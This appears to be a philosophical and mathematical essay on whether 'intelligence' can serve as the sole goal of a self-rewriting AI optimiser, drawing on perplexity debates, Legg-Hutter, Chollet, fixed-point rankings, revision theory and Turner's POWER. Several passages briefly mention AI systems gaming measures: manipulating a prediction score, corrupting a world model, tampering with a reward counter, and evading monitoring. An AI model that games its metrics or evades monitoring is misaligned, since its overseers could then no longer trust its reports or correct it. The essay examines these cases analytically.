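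Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, called this kind of measurement an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and ignores the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model learns to solve problems and write code by being rewarded for good results. Kaplan compared OpenAI's prediction scores with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gave the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

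| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

These models are old, but they show the problem clearly. An optimiser that changed from o3 into GPT-4.5 would get better at prediction but score lower on the capability index. GPT-4o and o3 predict almost equally well but are 22 points apart in capability, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes this gap largely to reinforcement learning. Similarly, the prediction score hardly changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the capability index rose from 130 to 140.

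Pachocki had already conceded, in a list of weaknesses that Mint quotes in *Explained*, that reasoning step by step makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. He defends the measure by arguing that better prediction later leads to entirely new abilities, which tests of present skills can't anticipate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one measure among several, but observes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Perplexity may help predict new abilities, but it can't be a complete measure of intelligence, because it misses most of the progress AI made in those years.

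Kaplan also worried that companies with a reason to beat the measure might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own dangers, or find ways to manipulate the prediction score. An intelligence-only optimiser would have the same incentive, with no other values to restrain it. Kaplan proposed combining several safeguards, including capability tests after training and direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring. This works for a limit, because developers can stop when any one measure crosses a threshold, but not for a terminal goal, because an optimiser has to decide how much of one measure to give up for another.

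To make such trades, the optimiser also needs to know how much intelligence a point on each scale represents. Pachocki admits that nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach, and he expects small improvements near that floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* similarly argues that a higher benchmark score usually means a model is better, but the size of the difference may tell us very little about how much better it is.

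If the test scores only rank systems, averaging planning and recall was a mistake from the start. Squaring both scores keeps every system in the same order on each test, so the squares are just as good. But with equal weights, the rewrite now raises the average from 0.445 to 0.45, so the system should accept a rewrite that it should have refused under the original scores. An intelligence score therefore has to specify the scale of each test as well as the weights.

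### Skill, practice and resources

None of these scores depends on how a system acquired its skill. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles for testing machine reasoning, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that how a system acquires skill matters most. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from those it has met before. If two students reach the same standard in chess, one after ten lessons and the other after a thousand, the first is more intelligent on this view.

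Legg and Hutter discuss an older version of the same idea, the psychologist Herbert Woodrow's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". They ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may learn faster but makes mistakes an adult would avoid, so the answer depends on how long each has to learn before the test.

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky instead measures the results a system achieves. He ranks all the possible outcomes by the system's own preferences and works out what share of them are at least as good as the one it reached. A share of one in a thousand means about 10 bits of optimisation power, and one in a million means about 20. His example is a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the ways to arrange its roughly 10<sup>29</sup> atoms would make a working car, so designing one takes a great deal of optimisation.

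A rewrite could make a system learn more slowly but let it practise for much longer. Before the rewrite, the system might play 100 practice games of an unfamiliar board game and reach the top thousandth of all possible strategies. After the rewrite, it might play 10,000 practice games and reach the top millionth. Its score on Yudkowsky's measure would double, from 10 bits to 20. If we also use those bits to measure skill, and hold prior knowledge and difficulty constant, the skill gained per practice game would fall from 0.1 bits to 0.002, making the system fifty times less intelligent by a simplified version of Chollet's measure.

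Yudkowsky would not accept the first figure as a measure of intelligence, because he distinguishes intelligence from optimisation power. He suggests measuring intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. He therefore considers evolution stupid by human standards, although it has produced butterflies, which human engineers can't. But to apply his measure to our example, we need to know which resources count. If practice games count, he agrees with Chollet that the rewrite makes the system less intelligent. If only computing time during the final match counts, and the rewrite hasn't changed that, the system has become twice as intelligent.

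Another of Leike and Hutter's theorems shows an extreme case, in which an ordinary computer program gets as close as one likes to AIXI's intelligence score by looking up AIXI's early moves in a stored table. The program can then do anything, because later moves have so little effect on the total. On Legg and Hutter's measure, replacing a capable learner with such a table could be a great improvement. Chollet would attribute nearly all of the table's success to prior knowledge, and the table would learn nothing new however long it ran.

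Dividing by resources also greatly lowers the table's score. Suppose each reward counts for 95 per cent as much as the one before, and the system can receive only two different signals at each step. To get within 0.01 of AIXI's score, the table would need to cover about 90 steps, which takes around 10<sup>27</sup> entries. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't penalise memory use, so an optimiser that followed it would not count storage on that scale against the table.

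For the planning-and-recall rewrite, the result on Chollet's view depends on what the recall test measures. If it measures stored facts, losing some of them needn't make the system less intelligent, as long as it can still learn quickly. If it measures how well the system retains what it has just learned, the loss would probably slow its learning and count against it. *A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024) describes intelligence as a combination of solving, which means resolving the uncertainty at each step, and planning, which means dividing a complex goal into smaller ones. Stored knowledge serves both but isn't a third component. A designer who followed Hochberg would give recall no separate weight, and would have to estimate how much the lost memory harmed solving and planning.

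### Whose intelligence, and when

A program can copy itself, so a change can leave more than one system to score. Suppose a system that scores 0.7 can replace itself with two systems that score 0.6 each. The total score rises from 0.7 to 1.2, while the average and the maximum both fall to 0.6. The goal "be more intelligent" doesn't specify which of these figures the optimiser should use.

Each choice has strange consequences when an optimiser has no other goal. If the total counts, a million copies of a program that scores 0.01 score far more than one brilliant system, and the easiest way to become more intelligent is to buy more computers. If the average counts, a group of two systems, one at 0.7 and the other at 0.5, can raise its score by deleting the second. If only the maximum counts, a group of ten should destroy nine members whenever that would raise the best one from 0.7 to 0.71.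 A designer could also score a program by its descendants, in which case a dull program with brilliant descendants would score highly.

The optimiser could instead treat the two systems as a single team and test them together. Legg and Hutter's formula allows this, because it applies to whatever produces the actions, whatever its internal workings. Two programs that agree on each move would count as one agent. But then it is hard to say what is part of the agent and what is not. One commenter on *Optimization* says that he could probably build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but might manage only a wooden bicycle on a desert island. Yudkowsky replies that this is why he talks of optimisation processes, since a nuclear power plant requires an economy and a history of science as well as engineers. A system that gained access to a good library might score higher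 on every test without changing its own program.

An intelligence score also has to specify whose clock it uses, because that determines whether a society that speeds up has become more intelligent. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter separates an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence, and compares what the participants would experience with what human observers would see. If a society of simulated minds and its simulated surroundings both run a thousand times faster, the minds notice no difference, while observers outside see a thousand years of history go by in one year.

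Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't measure time. The environment waits for the agent's next action, so a system that takes a year over each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a second. An optimiser that used the formula would accept a rewrite that made it thirty million times slower if its moves became very slightly better, even though it would then be helpless in a world that didn't wait for it.

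Even if we count in turns, we have to decide how many. Legg and Hutter compare two agents. The first quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle. The second spends 80 cycles exploring, earning an average of 0.2 per cycle, and then earns 1.0 per cycle from then on. After 100 cycles the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. Their totals are equal at 640 cycles, and by 1,000 the second is ahead, with 936 to 900. A rewrite that turned the first agent into the second would therefore count as degrading over 100 cycles but as an improvement over 1,000.

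The usual remedy is to discount later rewards by a fixed rate. If each reward counts for 95 per cent as much as the one before it, a reward of 0.7 ten steps ahead is worth about 0.42 today. Legg and Hutter reject this for their own measure, because any fixed rate makes the agent short-sighted about some tasks, and they want a single definition with no adjustable number in it. They instead require that no environment give more than 1 in total reward. Each environment then has its own timetable of rewards, and the value of patience depends on which environments have the most weight. The choice of reference machine sets those weights, so it now determines how much patience is worth, as the discount rate would have done.

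For a system that improves itself, the period over which intelligence is scored determines whether to make many ordinary upgrades. Suppose a system that scores 0.7 could go offline for a month and return at 0.8. If we add up its monthly scores and count the month offline as zero, the upgrade lowers the total by 0.7 in the first month and raises it by 0.1 in every later month. Over six months the total falls from 4.2 to 4.0, so the upgrade is degrading. Over a year it rises from 8.4 to 8.8, so the upgrade is an improvement. The totals with and without the upgrade are equal at eight months.

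Counting the month offline as zero is also questionable. We think of people as intelligent even while they are asleep and not using their intelligence. On that view, the month offline doesn't lower the score, and only the level afterwards matters. But if every further month offline would raise the level a little more, an optimiser that cared only about its eventual level would always have a reason to stay offline for another month, and it would never use the intelligence it had gained.

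## Whether the definition is circular, and when a circular definition still gives an answer

Legg and Hutter's formula and perplexity both depend on material from outside the system. If an intelligence-only optimiser ignores that material and consults only its own goal, its definition of intelligence seems circular, and a critic could conclude that no rewrite is better or worse than any other.

The critic's argument runs as follows:

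1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.
2. This system's only goal is intelligence.
3. So its intelligence is the ability to achieve the ability to achieve the ability to achieve, and so on without end.
4. A standard that refers only to itself can't rank anything.
5. So no rewrite is a degrading change.

The word "goals" in the opening premise could mean the goals a system holds or the goals it is tested on. A pupil who cares only about football can still take an algebra exam, and her mark depends on the examiner's questions. Legg and Hutter's measure likewise tests a system on goals that the system need not hold. An optimiser that wanted a higher score on this measure would have a goal with content. The critic's argument therefore works only if "goals" means the ones the system itself holds.

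The second premise is true by definition. The system would also have instrumental goals, such as getting more memory, but if intelligence has no content, neither does the value of memory as a means to it.

The endless regress in step 3 doesn't by itself stop the definition from giving an answer. If we define an ancestor as a parent or an ancestor of a parent, we can keep unpacking the definition forever, but it still counts your grandmother as an ancestor. If we delete "a parent or", the definition is consistent with nobody having any ancestors. The critic has to show in step 4 that the definition of intelligence is like the shortened version, because only some circular standards are.

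### An equation that makes every version worthless

To make the charge exact, let s be a version of the system and V(s) its value. On the critic's reading, a version is valuable only because it can reach other valuable versions. If we discount the future by a factor γ, the equation is

V(s) = γ × max V(s′)

where s′ stands for any version that s can reach in one step, including s itself if it makes no change.

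Suppose γ is 0.9 and the values have some upper limit. Let M be the lowest such limit. Every version is worth 0.9 times the best version it can reach, so no version is worth more than 0.9M. If M were positive, 0.9M would be a smaller upper limit, so M can't be positive. If the values also have a lower limit, a similar argument rules out negative values, so every version is worth exactly zero. Erasing the system's memory or doubling its planning ability would leave its value at zero, so in this case the critic is right that no change is degrading.

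If γ is 1, the value of a version is the value of the best version it can reach. Giving every version a value of zero still satisfies the equation, but so does giving them all the same value, whatever it is. If some changes are irreversible, versions can also have different values. Suppose the system can delete its planning module but can never rebuild it. Values of 7 for the intact version and 3 for the damaged one satisfy the equation, and so do values of 7 for both. The equation therefore doesn't determine whether the deletion is a serious loss or harmless.

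The logician Alessandro Padoa pointed out in 1900 that a definition hasn't fixed a new term's meaning if the term can have two different interpretations while everything else stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the test in its entry on definitions. The definition of "value" fails this test when γ is 1.

The usual equation for the value of a state contains one more term, a reward r(s) for being in the state itself:

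V(s) = r(s) + γ × max V(s′)

A single reward from outside the circle gives a definite value to every version that can reach it. Suppose one version earns a reward of 1 per cycle and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Staying in that version forever is worth 10. A version that earns nothing but is one step away is worth 9, and one that is two steps away is worth 8.1.

Vigna's history of self-referential scores, *Spectral Ranking* (2009), finds the same ingredient in a formula the sociologist Charles Hubbell published in 1965. In Hubbell's formula, a person's status comes partly from the status of the people who endorse them and partly from an outside contribution, which he called a boundary condition. His solution multiplies the outside contribution by a sum of powers of the endorsement table. When that sum converges and the outside contribution is zero, everybody's status is zero.

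The equation without rewards has non-zero solutions if the values can grow without limit. With γ at 0.9, a chain of versions could be worth 1, 1.11, 1.23 and so on, each worth nine tenths of the next. This resembles a speculative bubble, in which people pay ever more for an asset that yields nothing because they expect to sell it for more. If the chain has a last version, that version has nothing better to turn into, so it and every version before it are worth zero.

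### Two designs that build each other

The critic would win if every circular standard behaved like this one, but a small example shows that they don't. Suppose that in each cycle design A can build one A and two Bs, while design B can build one A. We score each design in proportion to the summed scores of what it builds. If a and b are the scores and λ is the constant of proportion, then

λa = a + 2b

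λb = a

Substituting a = λb from the second line into the first gives λ² = λ + 2, so λ is either 2 or −1. If λ were −1, one of the scores would be negative, so λ must be 2, and a is twice b. With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, A builds designs worth 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, and B builds a design worth 2. Each total is twice the builder's own score, as the definition requires.

Turning an A into a B therefore halves its score, so it is a degrading change. We ranked the two designs using only the facts about what each can build, without specifying what they are for or giving either a score from outside. This shows that a standard can refer to itself and still rank things.

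The scores are a fixed point, meaning they solve an equation in which they appear on both sides. We can also reach them by repetition. If both designs start with a score of 1 and we keep replacing each score with the sum of the scores of what the design builds, we get 3 for A and 1 for B, then 5 and 3, 11 and 5, 21 and 11, and 43 and 21. The ratio approaches 2. Each pair also gives the number of descendants in that generation, so one A has 43 in the fifth generation and one B has 21.

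This works partly because we solved for λ instead of choosing it in advance. If we had set λ to 3, the only solution would have been zero for both designs, as in the value equation. It also works because we added up everything a design builds. The value equation counts only the best version within reach, and under that rule A and B would tie, because both can build an A.

### When there is exactly one answer

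In the early twentieth century, Oskar Perron and Georg Frobenius proved a theorem that gives conditions under which such scores exist. *PageRank* (Franceschet, 2010), a survey of the mathematics behind Google's original ranking method, states it for a square table, or matrix. Here the matrix records, for each design, how many of every design it builds. If no entry is negative and the matrix is irreducible, meaning that every design leads to every other through some chain of building, then exactly one set of positive scores adds up to 1 and satisfies the definition.

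A and B meet this condition because each can build the other. Two designs that each build one copy of themselves and nothing else don't meet it. Their equations are λa = a and λb = b, so λ is 1 and any two scores satisfy them, even if one is a thousand times the other. If one design builds two copies of itself and the other builds one, both scores could be nonzero only if λ were both 2 and 1, so at least one score must be zero.

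Irreducibility is a demanding condition for a system that rewrites itself, because it requires that a damaged version can always turn itself back into the undamaged one, perhaps through many intermediate versions. A system that has deleted much of its own knowledge may be unable to do this. The definition sometimes still gives a clear answer when the condition fails. For example, if B can build nothing, A has a positive score and B scores zero, so turning into B is as bad as a change can be.

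Scores can also be unique and still depend on events too rare to notice. Suppose A and B each copy themselves once per cycle. A also builds a B about once in ten thousand cycles, and B builds an A about once in a million. The theorem applies, and A scores ten times as much as B. Swapping the two rare rates reverses that ratio. The mathematician Edmund Landau ran into this kind of difficulty with similar scores he proposed for chess players. Vigna reports that Landau later published an example, from his correspondence with Perron, in which small changes to the table produced paradoxical results.

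### Web pages, chess players and moral people

Under PageRank, a web page is important if important pages link to it. Franceschet explains this by imagining a surfer who clicks on links at random forever. A page's importance is the share of time the surfer spends there. A page with one link from a very important page can therefore outrank a page with many links from obscure ones.

The web does not meet the Perron–Frobenius condition, because some pages have no outgoing links and some groups of pages link only to one another. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, solved this by having the surfer follow a link with probability 0.85 and otherwise jump to a page chosen at random from the whole web. The surfer can now get from any page to any other, so there is exactly one set of positive scores.

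The same repair gives an answer for the two designs that only copy themselves, but not an informative one. Each design gets 85 per cent of its score from itself and 15 per cent from an outside share, so

a = 0.85a + 0.15u

where u is the share that the designer assigns to A. The solution is a = u. If the designer assigns equal shares, the designs tie, and if the designer assigns 90 per cent to A, then A scores 90 per cent. The circular part of the definition contributes nothing, and the ranking is whatever the designer put in.

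In 1873 the Austrian chess player Oscar Gelbfuhs proposed a method closer to the one we used to score A and B. Each player's score would be the sum of the scores of the opponents they had beaten, plus half the scores of those they had drawn with, and the sum would then be repeated with the new scores. According to Vigna, Landau objected in 1895 that the ranking depended on how many times one repeated the sum. Landau proposed using scores whose proportions stay the same when the sum is repeated. We scored A and B the same way, with "builds" in place of "beats".

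Biologists use a similar score for animals. The statistician Ronald Fisher defined an individual's reproductive value as its expected contribution to the future population. This value depends on the reproductive value of its offspring, and on its own later value if it survives. Suppose half of all juveniles grow up, and each adult has two young and then dies. The population stays level, and an adult is worth twice as much as a juvenile, because a juvenile has a 50% chance of becoming an adult.

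In *Eigenmorality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applies the idea to ethics by defining a moral person as someone who cooperates with moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. We can work out who is moral despite the apparent circularity by giving everyone equal moral credit at first, letting people earn more by cooperating with those who have credit, and repeating until the scores settle.

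Aaronson's former student Tyler Singer-Clark tested two versions of this on programs playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect. The versions differed only in the range of the scale for a player's niceness towards another. With a scale from 0 to 1, the program that always cooperates ranked first. With a scale from −1 to 1, players could earn credit by defecting against bad players, and the same program scored below the median.

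Aaronson also gives a case where both versions give badly wrong results. In it, 98 per cent of people are kind to one another and cruel to the other 2 per cent, who are kind among themselves and cruel in return. Both versions rate the majority as almost perfectly good and the minority as almost perfectly evil. He concedes that choosing between such measures is a moral judgement, so none of them can be the ultimate basis of morality. But he thinks they can still be useful, as Google's ranking is, even though its engineers needed some earlier idea of importance to design it.

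His concession applies to intelligence too. Somebody had to decide that A's score should come from what it builds, that each cycle should count equally and that two Bs should count twice as much as one. These are all judgements about what intelligence is.

### Intelligence or fertility

The score for A and B may not measure intelligence at all. Fisher's reproductive value has the same structure, and nobody thinks it measures intelligence. Isaac Newton had no children, so his work on gravity would add nothing to his score on a measure of this kind.

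The problem gets worse if we add a third design, C, which does nothing except make three copies of itself per cycle. Suppose A can build one C as well as its one A and two Bs. The solution now has λ = 3, with scores of 4 for C, 3 for A and 1 for B. C outranks A, even though A is the only design that can build all three. An optimiser that used this score would turn itself from an A into a C.

It might seem that we could remove the effect of sheer numbers by scoring each design on the average of what it builds. For A and B, the equations become

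λa = (a + 2b) / 3

λb = a

The only positive solution gives A and B the same score. Equal scores always satisfy an averaging rule, because the average of equal scores is that same score. If every design can lead to every other, the Perron–Frobenius theorem allows only one positive solution, so the scores must be equal. Counting only the best design that each can build also produced a tie. The difference between A and B therefore came entirely from their fertility, meaning how many things they build.

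One could defend fertility as a sign of intelligence when building is difficult. An engineer who gets three working computers out of a pile of parts is probably better than one who gets only one from the same pile. But this depends on what the engineers are building and what they had to work with, and the circular score reflects neither.

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) describes a circular score that doesn't reward copying. A program proposes another program at random, with its own fixed probabilities, and the system switches if the proposal scores better. A program's score is the average number of steps this process takes to get from that program to a target program, so lower is better. The definition is circular because the scores determine which switches the system makes, and the switches determine how long it takes to reach the target.

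Wang proves that a consistent set of scores exists for any finite collection of programs with a given target. The method gives the target a score of zero, then repeatedly adds the program with the shortest expected wait. In Wang's example, program 2 proposes program 1 three quarters of the time, program 3 proposes all four programs equally often, and program 4 never proposes program 1 but proposes program 2 58 per cent of the time. Program 1 nearly always proposes itself, and it proposes each of the others 1 per cent of the time.

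The table gives the method's scores when program 1 is the target, as in Wang, and when program 4 is.

| Program | Expected steps to program 1 | Expected steps to program 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 37.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 8 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 0 |

Changing the target exactly reverses the ranking, even though the programs are the same and both sets of scores are consistent. Each set measures how good a program is at leading to better programs, which sounds very close to what an intelligence-only optimiser values, but "better" has no meaning until somebody chooses the target.

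Wang's simulations suggest that a system with the right scores can improve quickly. In collections of up to about a million programs, the expected number of steps grew only logarithmically with the number of programs, and all 100 runs on the largest collection reached the target. But Wang had to calculate the scores beforehand, which takes longer than searching every program for the best one. A self-improving system would need a faster way to estimate them.

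### Chalmers's self-amplifying capacity

The philosopher David Chalmers avoids fertility in a different way in *The Singularity* (2010). He wanted to examine the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, without assuming that intelligence is a single measurable thing. He replaces intelligence with any self-amplifying mental capacity G, perhaps programming ability.

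Chalmers writes G′(x) for the highest level of G that a system x can create in another system. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if we can create a system with more G than we have and if, among the systems that follow, whenever one has more G than another, its G′ is higher by at least the same proportion. If our programming ability is 100 and we can build a system at 110, that system can build one at 121 or more, and the eighth generation passes 200. G′ depends only on the best system x can create, so making a thousand copies doesn't raise it.

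Chalmers defines G′ in terms of a G that we can already measure, so the definition isn't circular. For example, we could score every system on programming tests and then check whether good programmers create better ones. An optimiser with no independent measure would have to define G by G′, making a system's score the highest score of any system it could create. This is the value equation with γ = 1, which any constant satisfies. Such a score could never be self-amplifying either, because Chalmers requires us to be able to create something with more G than we have, and here the two levels are equal by definition.

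The optimiser might instead define a system's score as the best score it can create, divided by 1.1, so that each generation can be 10 per cent better than the last. This is the value equation with γ at about 0.91, and its only non-zero solutions are the bubbles, in which the scores rise for ever. Chalmers accepts that physics limits how far intelligence can grow. His argument allows for this, because a capacity measured independently can rise a long way and then stop. But if the optimiser's circular score has an upper limit, every system's score is zero.

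Chalmers also asks whether growth in a self-amplifying capacity would bring growth in the things we care about, which he calls H. He considers whether programming ability might explode without any matching growth in the ability to solve scientific or social problems. He leaves open how strong such correlations are, but thinks design ability will probably correlate at least with the ability to create systems that have these other capacities.

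This is a milder form of the fertility objection. A talent for creating creators might correlate with intelligence, in which case even a circular score would be good evidence of intelligence. But the optimiser would need a separate measure of intelligence to find out whether the two correlate.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the start of self-improvement to John von Neumann's work on machines that reproduce. Von Neumann thought that machines below a certain threshold of complexity could build only things simpler than themselves. The paper conjectures a similar threshold for self-improvement: a system can keep modifying itself only if its first self-improving program has a particular introspective structure. If the conjecture is right, it helps explain how a long sequence of rewrites could start. But we can assess a machine's complexity without considering what it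 will build next, and a purely circular standard of intelligence gives us nothing that we can assess independently in this way.

### Starting with a guess and revising it

Some philosophers have tried to ban circular definitions. Bertrand Russell, worried by paradoxes about truth and classes, proposed in 1908 that nothing may belong to a collection if we can define it only by referring to the whole collection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this principle gives no clear method for sorting ordinary definitions into good and bad. Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap's revision theory instead accepts circular definitions and studies how they behave.

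The encyclopedia illustrates the theory with an invented property, G (unrelated to Chalmers's). Something has G if it is Socrates, or if it is Plato and has G, or if it is Aristotle and doesn't have G. To apply the definition, we guess which things have G, use the guess to work out which things satisfy the definition, and take the result as a better guess. Socrates always has G after the first revision, and Xenocrates, who isn't in the definition, never does. Plato keeps whatever status our original guess gave him. Aristotle's status switches with every revision. In the theory, the verdicts on Socrates and Xenocrates are called categorical, and Plato and Aristotle are classed as pathological.

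Gupta, in *Finite Circular Definitions*, locates the content of a circular definition in this process of revision. A definition can therefore have content and still fail to settle every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) shows that self-reference can even settle everything. Take three sentences:

- P: "Q is true or R is true."
- Q: "P is true."
- R: "P is not true."

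Whatever truth values we guess at the start, after three revisions P and Q are true and R is false, and further revisions don't change this. The sentence "This sentence is true" keeps whichever truth value we first give it, as Plato does, while "This sentence is not true" switches at every revision, as Aristotle does.

The designs fall into the same groups. Whatever positive scores we first give A and B, A scores higher than B after the first revision and every later one, because it builds everything B builds, plus two Bs. The verdict that A outranks B is therefore categorical, like the verdict on Socrates. Two designs that only copy themselves behave like Plato, since they keep whatever scores we first give them.

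If A builds only Bs and B builds only As, each building one per cycle, every revision swaps their scores, so 5 and 3 become 3 and 5, then 5 and 3 again. The revision theory and the fixed-point method disagree about this case. The Perron–Frobenius theorem gives these designs one positive solution, a tie, but repeated revision never reaches it unless the scores start equal. Landau would have called the tie the right answer. Gupta and Belnap's approach suggests that the definition hasn't ranked the two designs, which seems more accurate, because the tie comes only from our decision to look for scores that don't change.

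Plato's case is more worrying for an optimiser. A system that began by rating its present design highest would find that rating confirmed at every revision, and so would one that began by rating a badly damaged version highest. Checking each system's standard against itself would never show which was mistaken, if either was. The optimiser could protect itself by accepting only rewrites that count as improvements whatever scores it starts from. Like Häggström's cautious rule, this would leave many pairs of versions unranked, and it would still prefer the copier C to A.

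### Whether self-reference restricts an agent's goals

The online essay on self-reference and orthogonality extends the charge of circularity to every powerful optimiser, including the paperclip maximiser, because each has to include itself in its model of the world. The essay divides such an AI into a part that searches for good actions and a part that keeps the model accurate. A clever enough search could satisfy its goal by corrupting the model so that the world seemed to be full of paperclips. To prevent this, the designers would have to add "don't break the world model" to the goal. The essay concludes that a powerful AI therefore can't have just any goal.

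Readers of the essay gave several good replies. One was that an accurate picture of the world is useful for almost any goal, so it needn't be a goal itself. If a paperclip maximiser considers deceiving itself, it uses its present, accurate picture to predict the result, finds that the plan would produce hardly any real paperclips, and rejects it. Another reader argued that if an AI wants only a high reading on its own counter, like Omohundro's chess robot, then tampering with the counter achieves its goal and does not count against the orthogonality thesis.

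These replies work for paperclips, because the maximiser can compare its picture with something other than its own mind. They don't work as well for an intelligence-only optimiser. Before it can use its present picture to judge a rewrite, the picture has to include some measure of how intelligent each version is. An accurate picture would contain every fact about what each version can build, but those facts alone don't determine whether the measure should be A's fertility, Wang's distance to a target or something else. (Löb's theorem, which limits what a system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs, raises a separate difficulty.)

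A third reply was that an agent whose goal refers to its own intelligence could build a separate optimiser to do the work. The essay's author answered that if each system's goal refers to the other, the circle still exists but runs through two systems. That is correct, but it doesn't show that the goal is defective, because A and B also form such a circle and have definite scores.

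## Supplying the goals that intelligence is measured on

Two designs that build each other can have definite scores without outside help, but those scores measure fertility. To score intelligence, an optimiser needs goals to measure it against, a problem philosophers encountered long before anyone built a computer.

### Wisdom about what?

In Plato's *Euthydemus* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1924), Socrates argues that wisdom is the only thing good in itself. He says that wealth, health and strength benefit people who know how to use them, but that a fool is better off without them because they let him do more damage. Socrates and a boy named Cleinias agree that everyone should try to become as wise as possible.

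They then try to work out which knowledge to acquire. Knowing how to turn rocks into gold is worthless to someone who doesn't know how to use gold. Generals capture cities but hand them over to politicians, much as quail-hunters pass their birds to quail-keepers. They arrive at the art of ruling, which directs all the others. Medicine produces health and farming produces food, but it is hard to say what ruling produces. It might make the citizens rich and free, but Socrates has already agreed that such things are neither good nor bad. So it must make people wise and good. When he asks what they will be good at, the only answer left is making other people good, and those people will do the same for others. Socrates compares the search to a labyrinth, because it has brought them back to where they started.

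Plato's *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, 1930) has a shorter version of this argument. Some refined people think the good is knowledge, but when asked which knowledge, they finally have to answer that it is knowledge of the good. That doesn't help anyone who doesn't already know what the good is.

The regress in the *Euthydemus* depends on Socrates' initial claim that only wisdom is good in itself. If freedom were also good in itself, ruling could be the knowledge of how to make people free, and the regress would end. Health or wealth would also end it. So the puzzle shows that wisdom can't be the only good if wisdom always means knowing how to get or use something good, but it doesn't show which other good we should add.

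The philosopher Bernard Reginster finds a similar gap in Nietzsche's idea of the will to power. In *Nietzsche's New Happiness*, Reginster (2007) argues that the will to power is a desire to overcome resistance, and that on its own it "lacks determinate content". A hard puzzle, for example, resists only people who want to solve it, so anyone who wants power must also want something else. Reginster calls the will to power a second-order desire, meaning a desire whose object includes another desire.

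Someone with a will to power also keeps using up their goals. Players who love a contest have to try to win it, but winning ends the contest. Reginster calls this the paradox of the will to power. Solved problems no longer offer any resistance, so a person with this desire needs new and perhaps greater challenges.

An optimiser that values only intelligence needs a supply of goals, because intelligence needs problems to solve, much as power needs opponents to overcome. But a person who enjoys overcoming opponents has to want to win, whereas a system can have the ability to win without wanting to. Similarly, a pupil who cares only about football still has some ability at algebra. The optimiser may therefore be able to treat its goals as exam questions, which test its ability without being things it values.

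### Averaging over many goals

One way to avoid choosing a goal is to use a great many and take the average. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In their set-up, an agent moves between states of the world, and a goal R is a rule that gives each state a reward. For goals drawn at random from some distribution, the POWER of a state s is

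POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V<sub>R</sub>(s) − R(s)]

Here V<sub>R</sub>(s) is the discounted total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn starting from s, and γ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control where it starts. The factor at the front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end gets the reward there, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two permanent resting places takes the better one, which averages 2/3. A change that cuts the choice from eight resting places to four lowers this average, and therefore POWER, from 8/9 to 4/5.

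But this formula assumes perfect behaviour, so it measures the agent's position and not its ability to choose well. If a rewrite ruined a chess program's judgement, the program's POWER would stay the same as long as it could still make the same moves. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where some choice of ticket would win, but it seems wrong to say that a ticket-buyer has the power to win. They therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the best behaviour the agent knows for each goal instead of the best possible behaviour.

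Their example has five end states, two of which are almost impossible to find. To reach either of these, an agent must pick one particular action from a set whose size is a number with about ten billion digits. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random scores 1/2. After finding the three easy end states, it can choose the best of them and scores 3/4. If it learns about all five, it scores 5/6. Its surroundings don't change, so the whole increase comes from knowing better how to use them. A rewrite that erased the two difficult routes would lower the score from 5/6 to 3/4, so it would be degrading.

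This second version gives an intelligence-only optimiser much of what it needs. It also shows how a weaker mind can misjudge its position. In the same example, going left leads to two easy end states, while going right leads to one easy and two difficult ones. Left is worth 2/3 to both agents, but right is worth 1/2 to the agent that knows only the easy routes and 3/4 to the agent that knows every route.

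The result still depends on the distribution of goals. If every goal in it rewards only the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER of any state. If the dead end means being switched off, an optimiser using this distribution would count switching itself off as a gain.

Turner and colleagues deal with this by comparing two states' POWER under many distributions. They take one distribution, shuffle which states get which rewards in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions give each of the two states more POWER. They prove that if one state offers a copy of every useful option that the other offers, even if the copies lead to different places, it has more POWER in at least as many shuffled versions as the other does.

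We can apply the vote to rewrites by treating the old and new versions of a system as two starting positions. Suppose there are eight possible outcomes, and each goal is to bring about one of them. If the old version can bring about three and the new version the other five, the new version wins five votes to three, even though it has lost every ability the old version had.

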